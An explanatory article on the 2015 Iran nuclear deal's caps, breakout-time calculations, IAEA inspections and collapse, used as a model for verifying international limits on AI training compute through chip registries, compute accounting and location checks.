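# The 2015 Iran nuclear deal as a model for verifying AI agreements

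## What did the 2015 Iran deal limit, and why was one year its measure?

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) is the nuclear agreement Iran reached in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted caps on its uranium enrichment and let international inspectors verify its compliance. In return, the other parties lifted their nuclear-related sanctions. The United States left in 2018, while Iran was complying, and the deal later collapsed.

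Researchers who want verifiable limits on artificial intelligence study the 2015 Iran deal (JCPOA) because it dealt with a similar kind of technology, one that has ordinary civilian uses and depends on specialised machines that outsiders can count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that states jointly halt dangerous AI development. *AI Breakout Time*, an essay of September 2026, borrows the Iran deal's central measure. Such proposals often regulate compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply to train or run AI systems. A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data. A compute threshold is the number of operations (FLOP) above which an agreement would ban a training run or require the developer to declare it or accept monitoring. The Iranian case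 bears on whether inspectors could detect cheating on such an agreement and, separately, whether the parties would keep to it.

### Enrichment

Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, typically to about 4% for power reactors and about 90% for weapons. Technicians turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into a centrifuge, which spins it at very high speed. The slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, leaving gas a little richer in uranium-235 near the axis. Each centrifuge changes the mixture very little, so plants pipe many together in cascades. Iran's cascades had about 170 centrifuges each.

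The separative work unit (SWU) measures the effort needed to enrich uranium. Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, does about one SWU a year, and the later IR-6 does about six. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so the negotiators argued more over numbers and quantities than over types of equipment.

A state can also build a bomb from plutonium, which forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor. The state extracts the plutonium chemically from the spent fuel, a step known as reprocessing. Iran was building a heavy-water reactor at Arak that was suited to producing plutonium.

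### From the interim freeze to Vienna

Iran had built its enrichment programme in secret. It acquired centrifuge technology from the network of the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan (Carnegie Endowment, 2014) and was building a large underground plant at Natanz when the programme became public in August 2002. In 2006 it resumed tunnelling into a mountain near Qom for what became the Fordow plant.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) reached agreements with Tehran in 2003 and 2004, but neither lasted long. In *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past*, Acton (2026) blames vague wording. Under the first agreement, Iran suspended enrichment "activities" but maintained that it could still make centrifuge parts and uranium hexafluoride. Under the second, it promised "objective guarantees" of peaceful use. The Europeans took this to mean a permanent end to enrichment, but Iran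 did not. From 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that Iran stop enriching and backed the demand with sanctions, but Iran kept installing centrifuges.

The talks sped up after Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidency in June 2013. On 24 November, Iran and the six powers agreed the Joint Plan of Action. Kerr, Nikitin and Garcia (2015) describe it in *Iran*, a Congressional Research Service report, as a freeze on many parts of the nuclear programme in exchange for some sanctions relief. Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, set out the terms in a March 2014 piece for Brookings. Iran would stop enriching uranium to near 20%, dilute or convert the gas it had already enriched to that level, install no more centrifuges and halt key work at Arak. In return, it would get back $4.2 billion of its own oil revenue, and the US would suspend sanctions on petrochemicals, gold and the car industry.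 The plan was meant to last six months but lasted twenty.

The interim text also settled the principle that Iran would go on enriching uranium under the final deal. According to the Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action*, that deal would contain "a mutually defined enrichment programme with practical limits". From then on, the negotiators argued about how much Iran could enrich.

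Einhorn's Brookings study describes Iran's elite as split over dealing with Washington. Hard-liners thought American power was waning and that Iran could do without a deal, while Rouhani's camp wanted the sanctions lifted and the economy growing. Neither camp would give up the nuclear programme or the option of building a weapon later, though there was little interest in building one soon. The six powers had evidence that Iran had worked towards a weapon until at least 2003, and they could not be sure what it would decide next. They wanted constraints tight enough that any future attempt to build a bomb would be slow and visible.

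That meant deep cuts to Iran's centrifuges. Common Dreams' *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* predicted in May 2014 that Iran would almost certainly refuse to reduce them to a fraction of their number. But Iran agreed at Lausanne on 2 April 2015 to cut them by about two-thirds, and the parties finished the full text in Vienna in July.

### The caps

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* endorsed the deal and includes its full text as an annex. Unless the text specifies otherwise, the nuclear limits run from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, so the ten-year caps would have ended in January 2026 and the fifteen-year caps in January 2031.

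| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | No higher than 3.67% uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stockpile | No more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at up to 3.67%, or the equivalent in other chemical forms | 15 years |
| Centrifuges at Natanz | No more than 5,060 IR-1s, in at most 30 cascades | 10 years |
| Newer centrifuges | Research with uranium on four named types only, without accumulating enriched uranium | 10 years; tests of up to 30 IR-6s and 30 IR-8s from year 8½ |
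| Enrichment sites | Natanz only | 15 years |
| Fordow | No enrichment of uranium and no nuclear material; 1,044 IR-1s stay, for other isotopes or idle | 15 years |
| Arak reactor | A new design of at most 20 megawatts (thermal) that makes no weapons-grade plutonium in normal operation | No end date; spent fuel leaves Iran for the reactor's lifetime |
| Other plutonium work | No further heavy-water reactors and no reprocessing | 15 years |

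Before the deal, Iran had about 19,000 installed centrifuges and about 10,000 kg of low-enriched uranium, according to *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, the White House fact sheet on the Lausanne framework. Iran moved its surplus centrifuges into monitored storage as spares. It had to dilute its surplus uranium or sell it abroad in return for natural uranium.

Some of the deal's terms are very detailed. When Iran tested cascades of IR-6 or IR-8 centrifuges, it had to mix the enriched and depleted streams back together so that the test left no enriched uranium. At Arak, it had to fill the openings of the old reactor vessel with concrete. The deal runs to 159 pages, and Acton credits this kind of detail with making it work where the vaguer European agreements had failed.

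### Why a year

The sole aim of the caps on uranium was to lengthen Iran's breakout time, which is the time Iran would need, after deciding to break the limits, to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Iran, P5+1 Agree on Framework Deal* puts that amount at 25 kg enriched above 90%. In early 2015, US officials estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months, and they wanted at least twelve.

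The choice of twelve months was political. Chin and Lincy (2015), in *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?*, trace the figure's first prominent appearance to a January 2014 interview with Gary Samore, who had recently left his post as the Obama administration's coordinator on weapons of mass destruction. Samore thought the White House would "settle for" a year's notice, which would leave "more than enough time to destroy the facility". By October, Secretary of State John Kerry was saying the standard for the talks was at least one year, and in February 2015 the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called it the powers' "key red line".

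Time is a reasonable measure because what matters is whether Iran could make bomb material before anyone stopped it. In *Inflection Point*, Kahl defined a breakout capability as the ability to make that material so quickly or so secretly that other countries could not detect it and respond in time. The year had to give other countries time to detect the effort, impose new sanctions and, if those failed, take military action.

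Critics doubted that a year was enough time to stop Iran from building a bomb. Chin and Lincy cite the Princeton physicist Robert Goldston, who thought it illusory that new sanctions would within a year reverse a decision to build one, and they conclude that the benchmark rested on the threat of force. *The Iran Time Bomb*, an op-ed that the Bahraini think tank Derasat republished, adds that US agencies might spend months confirming a violation before anyone put a case for action to the president. The critics were probably right about sanctions, since the interim deal came seven years after the UN measures began in 2006, though a year left ample time for air strikes.

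The measure is crude in other ways too. It covers only the time needed to produce enough uranium for a bomb. Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, estimated that turning the uranium into a weapon would take a further 6 to 18 months. The measure also assumes that Iran would race to enrich uranium for a single bomb, in plants where inspectors were already present. The Carnegie Endowment considered a secret plant the more likely danger. No cap at Natanz could prevent one, so the deal relied on inspections for that.

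### The breakout calculation

A simplified model in the 2026 blog post *Coming Up Short* shows how the caps produced something near a year. Enrichment splits a feed (F) into a richer product (P) and depleted leftovers, or tails (T). No uranium-235 disappears on the way, so the uranium-235 shares of the three (x with the matching letter) fix how much feed each kilogram of product needs:

F ÷ P = (xP − xT) ÷ (xF − xT)

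For 90% product from 3.67% feed, with tails of 1.5%, this is 0.885 ÷ 0.0217, or about 40. The separative work follows from a standard formula:

SWU = P·V(xP) + T·V(xT) − F·V(xF), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x ÷ (1 − x)]

Making 1 kg of weapons-grade uranium takes about 40 kg of 3.67% feed and about 40 separative work units (SWU), so 25 kg takes about 1,000 kg of feed and about 1,000 SWU.

Each kilogram of the 3.67% uranium feed takes about 8.5 kg of natural uranium and 4.7 SWU to make. (The post gives the tails at this stage as 0.003%, a misprint for 0.3%, the value that yields 4.7.) Making 1,000 kg therefore takes 4,700 SWU, more than four-fifths of the work needed to enrich natural uranium into enough material for a bomb. A state with a large stock of reactor-grade uranium has already done most of that work.

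The model starts from the JCPOA limits of 300 kg in stock and 5,000 SWU a year, and assumes Iran adds two cascades of IR-1s, or 340 machines, each month. In the first month Iran makes 5,000 ÷ 12 ÷ 4.7, or about 89 kg. Output rises to about 125 kg in the seventh month as the new cascades start, and the stock passes 1,000 kg at the end of that month. The last step, from 3.67% to 90%, takes a little under two more months, for a total of about nine. Operators would also need time to reconfigure cascades laid out for reactor fuel, which brings the total "closer to a year". The post acknowledges that this part of the estimate is rough. The official estimate drew on more detailed work. A US statement reproduced by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) credits experts from the Department of Energy and its national laboratories.

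The model is slightly pessimistic because it treats the 300 kg cap as 300 kg of uranium. The cap applies to uranium hexafluoride, which is only about two-thirds uranium by weight, so Iran would start with about 203 kg of uranium and reach 1,000 kg in the eighth month.

The same arithmetic shows why the negotiators needed both main caps, since either one alone would have left breakout time roughly where it stood before the deal. If Iran had kept its large stockpile and cut only its machines, it would have needed just the final 1,000 SWU, which 5,000 IR-1s supply in about two and a half months. If it had kept 19,000 machines running and cut only its stockpile, it would have needed about 4,300 SWU, which those machines supply in less than three months.

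Alan Kuperman, a political scientist at the University of Texas, argued that the real breakout time was about three months even with both caps. In a reply published by the Belfer Center, he subtracted two months for near-20% uranium that Iran held in solid form and could turn back into gas, and another month for spare centrifuges that it could take out of storage, starting with 1,000 more efficient IR-2s. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, by an author who had worked on the US fact sheet for the interim deal, answers the point about centrifuges. Iran had never installed more than 5,000 to 6,000 machines in a year, because centrifuges break when the work is hurried, and inspectors would be unlikely to miss an attempt. That pace is 420 to 500 machines a month, somewhat above the 340 in the model, but putting 500 into the model still gives seven months for the first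 stage. The IR-2s are a stronger objection, since each does the work of several IR-1s. The final text largely addressed Kuperman's concern about the solid uranium. It required Iran to make its near-20% oxide into reactor fuel plates, dilute it or send it abroad, and for 15 years barred it from running a plant to turn the plates back into gas.

### Better centrifuges, same caps

A cap on the number of centrifuges limits enrichment only as long as their efficiency stays the same. During the talks, Heinonen and Henderson warned in *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink* that more efficient centrifuges would shorten the breakout time. After the US withdrew from the deal, Iran developed such centrifuges and installed them in large numbers.

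*Coming Up Short* reruns the model with what Iran could do by 2025. It assumes that Iran installs six new cascades a month instead of two, and that each new machine does about 6 SWU a year instead of one. It keeps the JCPOA's starting point of 5,000 IR-1s and 300 kg of low-enriched uranium. In this scenario, Iran adds about 6,000 SWU of annual capacity every month, which is more than the total capacity the deal permitted at Natanz. Iran accumulates the 1,000 kg of feed it needs in just over three months, and total breakout time falls to between four and five months.

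Stricter caps would recover only part of the lost breakout time. Even if Iran started with no installed centrifuges and no enriched uranium, the post's estimate is six or seven months, less than the year the JCPOA achieved while allowing both. The estimate depends on Iran having enough centrifuges in storage or the means to make them, and nobody outside Iran knows how much of either survived the attacks on its facilities. Slow manufacturing would lengthen the breakout time. But a deal can remove only equipment, not the skill of building and installing it, and caps already at zero can't be lowered to compensate.

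### The sunset clauses

The negotiators knew that better centrifuges were coming and allowed for them in the deal. Most of the JCPOA's caps had sunset clauses, which set dates for them to end. From the end of year eight, Iran could build up to 200 IR-6 and 200 IR-8 centrifuges a year, at first without rotors. The cap on centrifuge numbers would lapse in year ten, and the limits on enrichment level and stockpile would lapse in year fifteen.

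Critics saw this as the deal's central flaw. The Bipartisan Policy Center warned that the machines built from year eight would give Iran a "surge capacity" as soon as the initial period ended. Two years of IR-6 production would yield 400 machines. At 6 SWU each, they would have about half the capacity of the capped plant. BICOM, a British group that works on Israel, argued that the deal accepted Iran as a threshold state and would ultimately let breakout time fall almost to zero.

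President Obama acknowledged to NPR in April 2015 that Iran might have advanced centrifuges in years 13 to 15 of the deal, and that by then "the breakout times would have shrunk almost down to zero" (Iran Watch, *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework*, 2015). BTPM (2015), a public broadcaster, reported that House Speaker John Boehner was among the Republicans who seized on the remark.

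Obama argued that the alternative was worse. Iran was already two or three months from having enough uranium for a bomb. The deal would lengthen that warning time for more than a decade. Inspectors would learn far more about the programme during those years, and a later president would still have every option that existed in 2015. Iran might change in the meantime, but Obama's argument did not depend on it. He did overstate how long the one-year warning would last, saying "13, 14, 15 years" when the White House had promised at least ten in its fact sheet.

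Defenders also pointed to commitments that would outlast the caps. Inspectors would monitor centrifuge rotors for 20 years and uranium ore for 25. Iran would remain bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids it to acquire nuclear weapons. The White House also said Iran would adhere permanently to the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. But the final text committed Iran only to apply the protocol provisionally and to seek its parliament's ratification after about eight years.

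Critics compared the JCPOA with a permanent settlement, while defenders compared it with no deal. A permanent settlement would have required Iran to agree to give up large-scale enrichment for good, but Brookings' account of Iranian politics in 2014 found virtually no support there for gutting the programme. The critics' forecast about advanced centrifuges was sound, but it came true because the United States left the deal in its third year, before any of the enrichment caps had expired.

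## How was compliance checked, and which checks would work on AI chips?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, had to confirm that Iran kept to the caps at its declared sites and look for signs of secret sites.

The IAEA was not a party to the deal. It worked mainly under Iran's safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, which obliges Iran to declare its nuclear material and let the agency check the declaration. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol, which gives the agency wider access, from January 2016 to February 2021 (IAEA, 2025). The deal added further measures, most lasting 10 to 25 years. Hibbs and Persbo judged in *Verification in Iran* (2015) that the agency already did nearly all of this work routinely, in Iran or elsewhere. The work was also cheap: the protocol and the deal's checks cost €9.2 million a year, according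 to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2018).

### Declared sites

Inspectors could enter the Natanz and Fordow plants every day if they asked. Between visits they relied on monitoring devices. Seals on stored centrifuges would show if anyone had opened them, and electronic seals reported their status automatically. Cameras recorded movement around the equipment. Enrichment monitors on the pipes measured the share of uranium-235 in the gas as it flowed, so inspectors did not have to wait for laboratory results.

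Hibbs and Persbo thought Iran would probably fail if it tried to cheat at these plants. The agency had designed its methods for much larger facilities. At plants as small as Iran's, diverting enough material unnoticed would have taken many years, if not decades. Countries that sought the bomb have mostly avoided inspected facilities for that reason.

The AI equivalent of a visit to Natanz is a visit to a data centre. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose that inspectors match each chip's identifier against a declared inventory, look for tampering and confirm that the site's total computing power is within the limit. They cite New START, the US-Russian nuclear arms treaty, which allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Baker (2023) roughly calculates, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, that the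 direct cost of such visits would be no higher than what states already accept for nuclear inspections. There is still no agreement or inspectorate, but the *Summary* published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in March 2026 finds that the visits could begin almost at once with current technology.

Counting chips shows how much computing a site can do, but not what it computes. At Natanz, monitors measured how enriched the uranium was. No comparable instrument exists for AI, so researchers propose checking records of chip use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this compute accounting. The operator would log every job, and a verifier would rerun a sample of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results with the log. The operator would then have to show that the unexplained chip-hours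 are too few for a forbidden training run.

An invented example shows how precise the accounting must be. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁵ operations, roughly what the most powerful models of 2024 took, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Each chip does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a banned run takes about 7 million chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 chips supplies 2.4 million chip-hours a day and could finish the run in three days. If the verifier can account for 99% of the data centre's activity, the remaining 1% would take more than nine months to add up to one run. If 10% were unaccounted for, it would take only a month. The accounts would therefore have to be very accurate, and even more so if several sites could pool their unexplained hours.

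Nobody can do this accounting today against a determined state. Scher and Thiergart call the shared data centre "a tall order". *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified now but could be after about five years of serious effort. This conclusion rests on pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss.

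*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes six layers of verification for uses of thousands of chips over several months. According to the paper, any one layer could verify compliance on its own if states built it in full.

| Layer | How it would work | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip logs traces of its own activity for confidential analysis | Some versions are common for cybersecurity; resisting a state raises unsolved problems |
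| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and check it against the declared job | Can be added to existing chips; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total use, for comparison with the log | Can be added to existing chips; unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Ready to use; effect uncertain |
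| Staff interviews | Verifiers look for inconsistent accounts | Ready to use; effect uncertain |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence by their own means | In use in other fields; hard for third parties to check |

The hardware-based checks for AI chips are not ready, though the checks that depend on people are. In Iran, the instruments were the mature part of the system. Wasil and colleagues find one commercial precedent for chips that restrict their own use, Nvidia graphics cards whose firmware detected cryptocurrency mining, but stopping hobbyists is far easier than stopping a government. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that developers could design and test one kind of add-on security processor in less than two years, but MIRI's 2026 summary still describes it as a proposal.

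### The supply chain

A secret enrichment plant needs uranium and centrifuges that inspectors have not counted, so the deal extended monitoring to the supply of both. The IAEA was to follow all of Iran's uranium ore concentrate to the conversion plant at Esfahan, where it becomes the raw material for enrichment. Iran was to declare every rotor tube and bellows, the fast-spinning parts of a centrifuge, along with the machines that make them. The agency also tested the carbon fibre that went into the rotors. Iran would therefore have needed a second supply chain, from the mine to the centrifuge hall, to enrich uranium in secret.

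The deal also created an approved channel for nuclear-related imports, which Baker considers its only new monitoring mechanism. When a company wanted to sell Iran a controlled item, its government submitted a proposal. According to *Information on the Procurement Channel*, a guide from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), a working group of the deal's parties reviewed the proposal and made a recommendation to the UN Security Council, which decided. The channel covered nuclear goods and dual-use goods, which are industrial items that also have nuclear uses. Exporting states also had to submit proposals for any other items they judged could contribute to a breach of the deal.

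The channel was rarely used. Frazier (2024), in *Eighteenth six-month report of the Facilitator*, counted 52 proposals from five countries in almost nine years. The Council approved 37 and refused five, and the governments concerned withdrew ten. Decisions took 50 days on average. UN News' *At Security Council, top UN political official outlines status of resolution* (2017) reported that in January 2017 the UN's political chief knew of no nuclear-related sales to Iran that broke the rules. The Washington Institute's *In the Scramble to Save the Iran Deal, Don't Forget Procurement* pointed to suspicious purchases outside the channel and criticized the UN and the IAEA for depending on weak self-reporting. That criticism is fair, because a licensing system only covers the purchases that people submit to it. But the channel did make violations easier to define. If a controlled item reached Iran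 without approval, the sale was a breach, and nobody had to prove what Iran meant to do with the item.

The AI counterpart is to register each advanced chip when it is made and then track it. This is easier for chips than for uranium, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and they depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML, whereas uranium mines and processing plants are spread around the world. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum chip output from its floor area and the number of these machines. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find and could be used together for one training run.

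Chips could also confirm their location. A server sends a chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 km of the server. Several servers in different places can narrow the area. The method fails if someone extracts the key, because the reply then shows only where the key is. MIRI finds that current chips do not protect their keys against a well-resourced attacker, so location checks are not yet good enough for a treaty between rivals.

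Chips that have already been sold are a harder problem. Iran gave the IAEA an initial inventory of its rotors and kept its centrifuges in a few known halls. The advanced chips in circulation have no built-in tracking, and Wasil and colleagues conclude that states would have to retrofit them or phase them out. A register that begins at the factory would be reliable for new chips, but states would have to rely on sales records, inspections and intelligence to account for older ones. The register would cover a larger share of chips as operators replaced their hardware.

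Export controls are the closest existing equivalent for chips to the Iran deal's purchasing channel. In 2025 Baker and colleagues noted that the United States was controlling exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries. But one government sets those rules for its own purposes, and an export licence does not show where a chip is a year later. The controls do help verification by keeping chips in fewer countries, which Scher and Thiergart point out reduces the number of governments that must agree to inspections.

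### Suspected undeclared sites

The IAEA's standard safeguards focused on declared facilities, and Baker finds that they repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. States responded in the 1990s with the Additional Protocol, and Baker knows of no major failure where it has been in force. Under the protocol, the agency can visit parts of a declared site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours in some cases. It can also take environmental samples at undeclared locations.

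The deal added a deadline for disputes over such places. If the agency still had concerns after asking Iran for an explanation, it could request access in writing. The two sides then had 14 days to agree on a solution. If they failed, the Joint Commission, the deal's eight-member governing body, had seven days to advise, by consensus or at least five votes, on what Iran must do. Iran then had three days to comply, for a total of 24. The United States, the E3 and the EU held five of the eight votes, so Iran, Russia and China could not block a decision.

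Some American critics wanted inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, appeared to promise them in April 2015. Three months later, Secretary of State John Kerry said that arms control had no such standard. Hibbs and Persbo agree with the officials who said that only a military occupation could make such inspections possible. Inspectors came close to having that access in Iraq, but only after its defeat in the Gulf War.

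Whether 24 days was too long depends on what inspectors were looking for. Uranium dust is very hard to remove. Hibbs and Persbo were confident that even after 24 days, sampling would find traces of any uranium Iran had handled, provided the agency knew where to look. They were much less confident about detecting weapons research that used no nuclear material.

For AI, Wasil and colleagues propose challenge inspections, modelled on the short-notice visits available under the chemical weapons treaty. Inspectors could visit a suspected data centre today if its government allowed it, but no agreement gives anyone the right to demand access. Satellite images, heat and electricity use could help inspectors choose sites. A 24-day wait would undermine AI inspections far more than those in Iran, because a finished computation leaves no residue comparable to uranium particles. An AI agreement would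 need faster access or reliable records made before the dispute began.

### What inspectors found in Iran

The inspections of declared sites produced clear results. In March 2018 the IAEA told its board that Iran was implementing its commitments and that inspectors had visited every location they needed to. In May, two weeks after President Trump announced the US withdrawal, the IAEA reported that Iran had 123.9 kg of low-enriched uranium, below the limit of 202.8 kg (the uranium in 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride). It also reported that Iran had kept to the caps on centrifuges and enrichment level and had no nuclear material at Fordow.

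The agency was more guarded about undeclared activity in the same report. It said that its evaluation was "ongoing" and that "timely and proactive cooperation" over access would increase confidence. It had therefore verified that Iran was keeping to the caps, but had not concluded that Iran had no undeclared activity.

In January 2018, Israeli agents took an archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented it in April as proof that Iran had lied about its weapons programme. In September he told the UN that Iran had kept nuclear material at another warehouse, in Turquzabad. The IAEA's director general replied in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano* (2018) that the agency took no information "at face value" and sent inspectors only where needed. Inspectors went to Turquzabad in 2019 and to two more undeclared places,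 Varamin and Marivan, in 2020, and found traces of uranium, according to the IAEA (2025).

In June 2020 the agency's new head, Rafael Grossi, said that Iran had refused access to two locations for more than four months, according to Crisis Group. The agency was using the Additional Protocol, not the deal's 24-day procedure. That procedure was weaker by then, because without the United States the E3 and the EU had only four votes.

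The IAEA concluded in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Turquzabad, Varamin and Lavisan-Shian. It linked the sites to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025) reported that material or heavily contaminated equipment from that programme had been at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. Iran blamed sabotage for the contamination. The agency's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations in June 2025, and Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution* notes that the agency accused Iran of having "sanitized locations".

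These findings concern work done long before the deal and Iran's failure to declare it. They do not show that Iran exceeded the 2015 caps on enrichment, stockpile or centrifuges. But Iran was still hiding undeclared material or equipment at Turquzabad during the deal's first two years, while the IAEA was reporting that Iran was meeting its commitments.

Critics conclude that the deal was too lenient about the past. The parties had agreed to settle the question of Iran's earlier weapons work by December 2015, before sanctions relief began, and the agency closed that file on time. Yet the agency began investigating the four sites only in 2019. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) points out that the agency's 2025 report was the first to reveal its assessment that the sites were directly connected to Iran's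 missing nuclear material. On this view, inspectors had an incomplete baseline for the new programme because they never obtained a full account of the old one.

By contrast, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* treats the inquiry as routine accounting for nuclear material, which the agency must do however old the activity is, and rejects Iran's claim that the agency was reopening its weapons investigation. Defenders of the deal can add that the inspectors entered the three sites under the Additional Protocol, which Iran was applying only because of the deal.

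The critics are right about the baseline, and the defenders are right that the caps held and that the deal's access rules helped expose the old sites. Israel's intelligence service, not routine inspection, identified Turquzabad, and sampling then supplied evidence that did not depend on trusting Israel. Inspectors under an AI agreement could get similar tips, but they would have much more trouble confirming them.

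### What uranium has and AI lacks

Uranium that leaves one container has to turn up in another, so inspectors can compare the opening stock and deliveries with what remains. In May 2018, the IAEA could divide Iran's 123.9 kg into 110.4 kg in uranium hexafluoride, 6.1 kg in oxides, 4.3 kg in fuel and 3.1 kg in scrap. If the figures had not added up, it would have known that some uranium was missing. This method depends on access. In January 2026, the IAEA (2026) warned Iran that it could not rule out diversion without declarations and visits.

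Inspectors can also add up computing time, but they can't measure it again after it is used, as they can reweigh uranium when they doubt Iran's books. If they doubt a data centre's log, they can only rerun the job or look for other records. Baker sees no obvious AI equivalent to the particles that enrichment scatters.

The deal banned Iran from using computer models to simulate nuclear explosives, a rule that was hard to verify. The IAEA's 2018 report gives figures for uranium, centrifuges and heavy water, but on this ban and the related weapons-design clauses it states only that verification "continues". An AI agreement would consist largely of similar rules about how computers are used.

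Permitted and forbidden work are also harder to tell apart on AI chips than in centrifuges. Centrifuges can make both reactor fuel and bomb material, but the two differ in enrichment, which a detector can measure. Most chips that run a finished model for its users can also train a new one. Scher and Thiergart's most promising idea is to restrict communication between groups of chips. In large-scale training, chips must constantly exchange corrections to the model, whereas answering users requires sending little more than text. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but limit their connection to everything outside. The group could still serve users but would be of little use in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, although inspectors would have to monitor the hardware.

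The most basic difference between uranium and a trained AI model is that the model can be copied. Iran could reduce its stockpile by shipping surplus uranium abroad. A trained model is a file of numbers, known as its weights, and a developer who hands over or deletes one copy may still have another. Inspectors would not find that copy by counting chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing the weights inside a data centre and monitoring that site closely, which works only if the monitoring starts before anyone has made a copy.

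## Why did the deal come apart?

Inspectors could confirm that Iran was keeping to the caps, but their findings did not oblige any party to stay in the deal.

### A deal without legal force

In November 2015 the State Department answered a letter from Mike Pompeo, a Republican congressman who had asked why the text sent to Congress was unsigned. According to an extract in Lawfare, a national-security law site, the department replied that the JCPOA was "not a treaty or an executive agreement" but a set of political commitments. An executive agreement is one that a president concludes without a Senate vote. The conservative blog Legal Insurrection printed a further passage, in which the department argued that success would depend on verification, not on signatures or legal force.

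President Obama had a practical reason to avoid a treaty. The Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, usually 67 votes, and Republicans held 54 of the 100 seats. A nonbinding deal needed no such approval, as FPRI (2015), a foreign-policy institute, pointed out during the talks. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such a deal.

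In May 2015 Congress gave itself a say in the deal by passing the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act. The act gave Congress 60 days to study the deal before Obama could lift the sanctions that Congress had written into law. Congress could block that relief by passing a resolution of disapproval, but it would then have needed two-thirds of both houses to override Obama's veto. On 10 September, 58 senators voted to move the resolution to a final vote and 42 voted against. The resolution needed 60 votes to advance, so the deal survived.

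The act also required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying, but it did not oblige any president to stay in the deal. Congress had not repealed its sanctions, either. Obama had suspended them with waivers that lapsed after a few months unless renewed. The Congressional Research Service (2018) noted that both the Obama and Trump administrations treated the deal as nonbinding, although some disputed this. On that reading, a president could leave without a vote in Congress by letting the waivers lapse.

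### The US withdrawal

Donald Trump renewed the waivers during his first year in office while demanding stricter terms. In October 2017 he refused to certify the deal. Congress could then have restored its sanctions by a fast-track vote, but did not. On 8 May 2018 Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal. He objected that its main limits would expire, that inspections were too weak, and that it ignored Iran's ballistic missiles and its support for armed groups abroad. He also cited the nuclear archive that Israel had presented the week before.

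Most of these were complaints about the deal's terms, not allegations that Iran had broken them. Acton recalls that, three months earlier, Trump's director of national intelligence had publicly assessed that Iran was complying. The IAEA's report that May confirmed that Iran was within the caps.

The United States reimposed sanctions in August and November 2018. It also threatened to penalize foreign companies that traded with Iran, so European firms pulled out even though their governments had stayed in the deal. Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX to handle trade with Iran without using dollars, but it completed only one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023. In May 2019 the United States ended the exemptions that had let some countries keep buying Iranian oil. By then Iran was still keeping to the caps but getting little of the trade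 it had accepted them for.

### Iran's steps away from the limits

On 8 May 2019, a year after Trump's announcement, Iran said it would stop observing parts of the deal. It gave the remaining parties 60 days to protect it from US sanctions. In July it exceeded both the stockpile cap and the 3.67% enrichment limit, and in November it resumed enrichment at Fordow. In January 2020, two days after a US strike killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, Iran said it would no longer observe any limit on enrichment.

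Iran argued that the deal allowed all this, because the text recorded Iran's position that renewed sanctions would be grounds to stop meeting its commitments. Iran announced what it was doing and the IAEA measured it, although inspectors had prepared to catch hidden violations.

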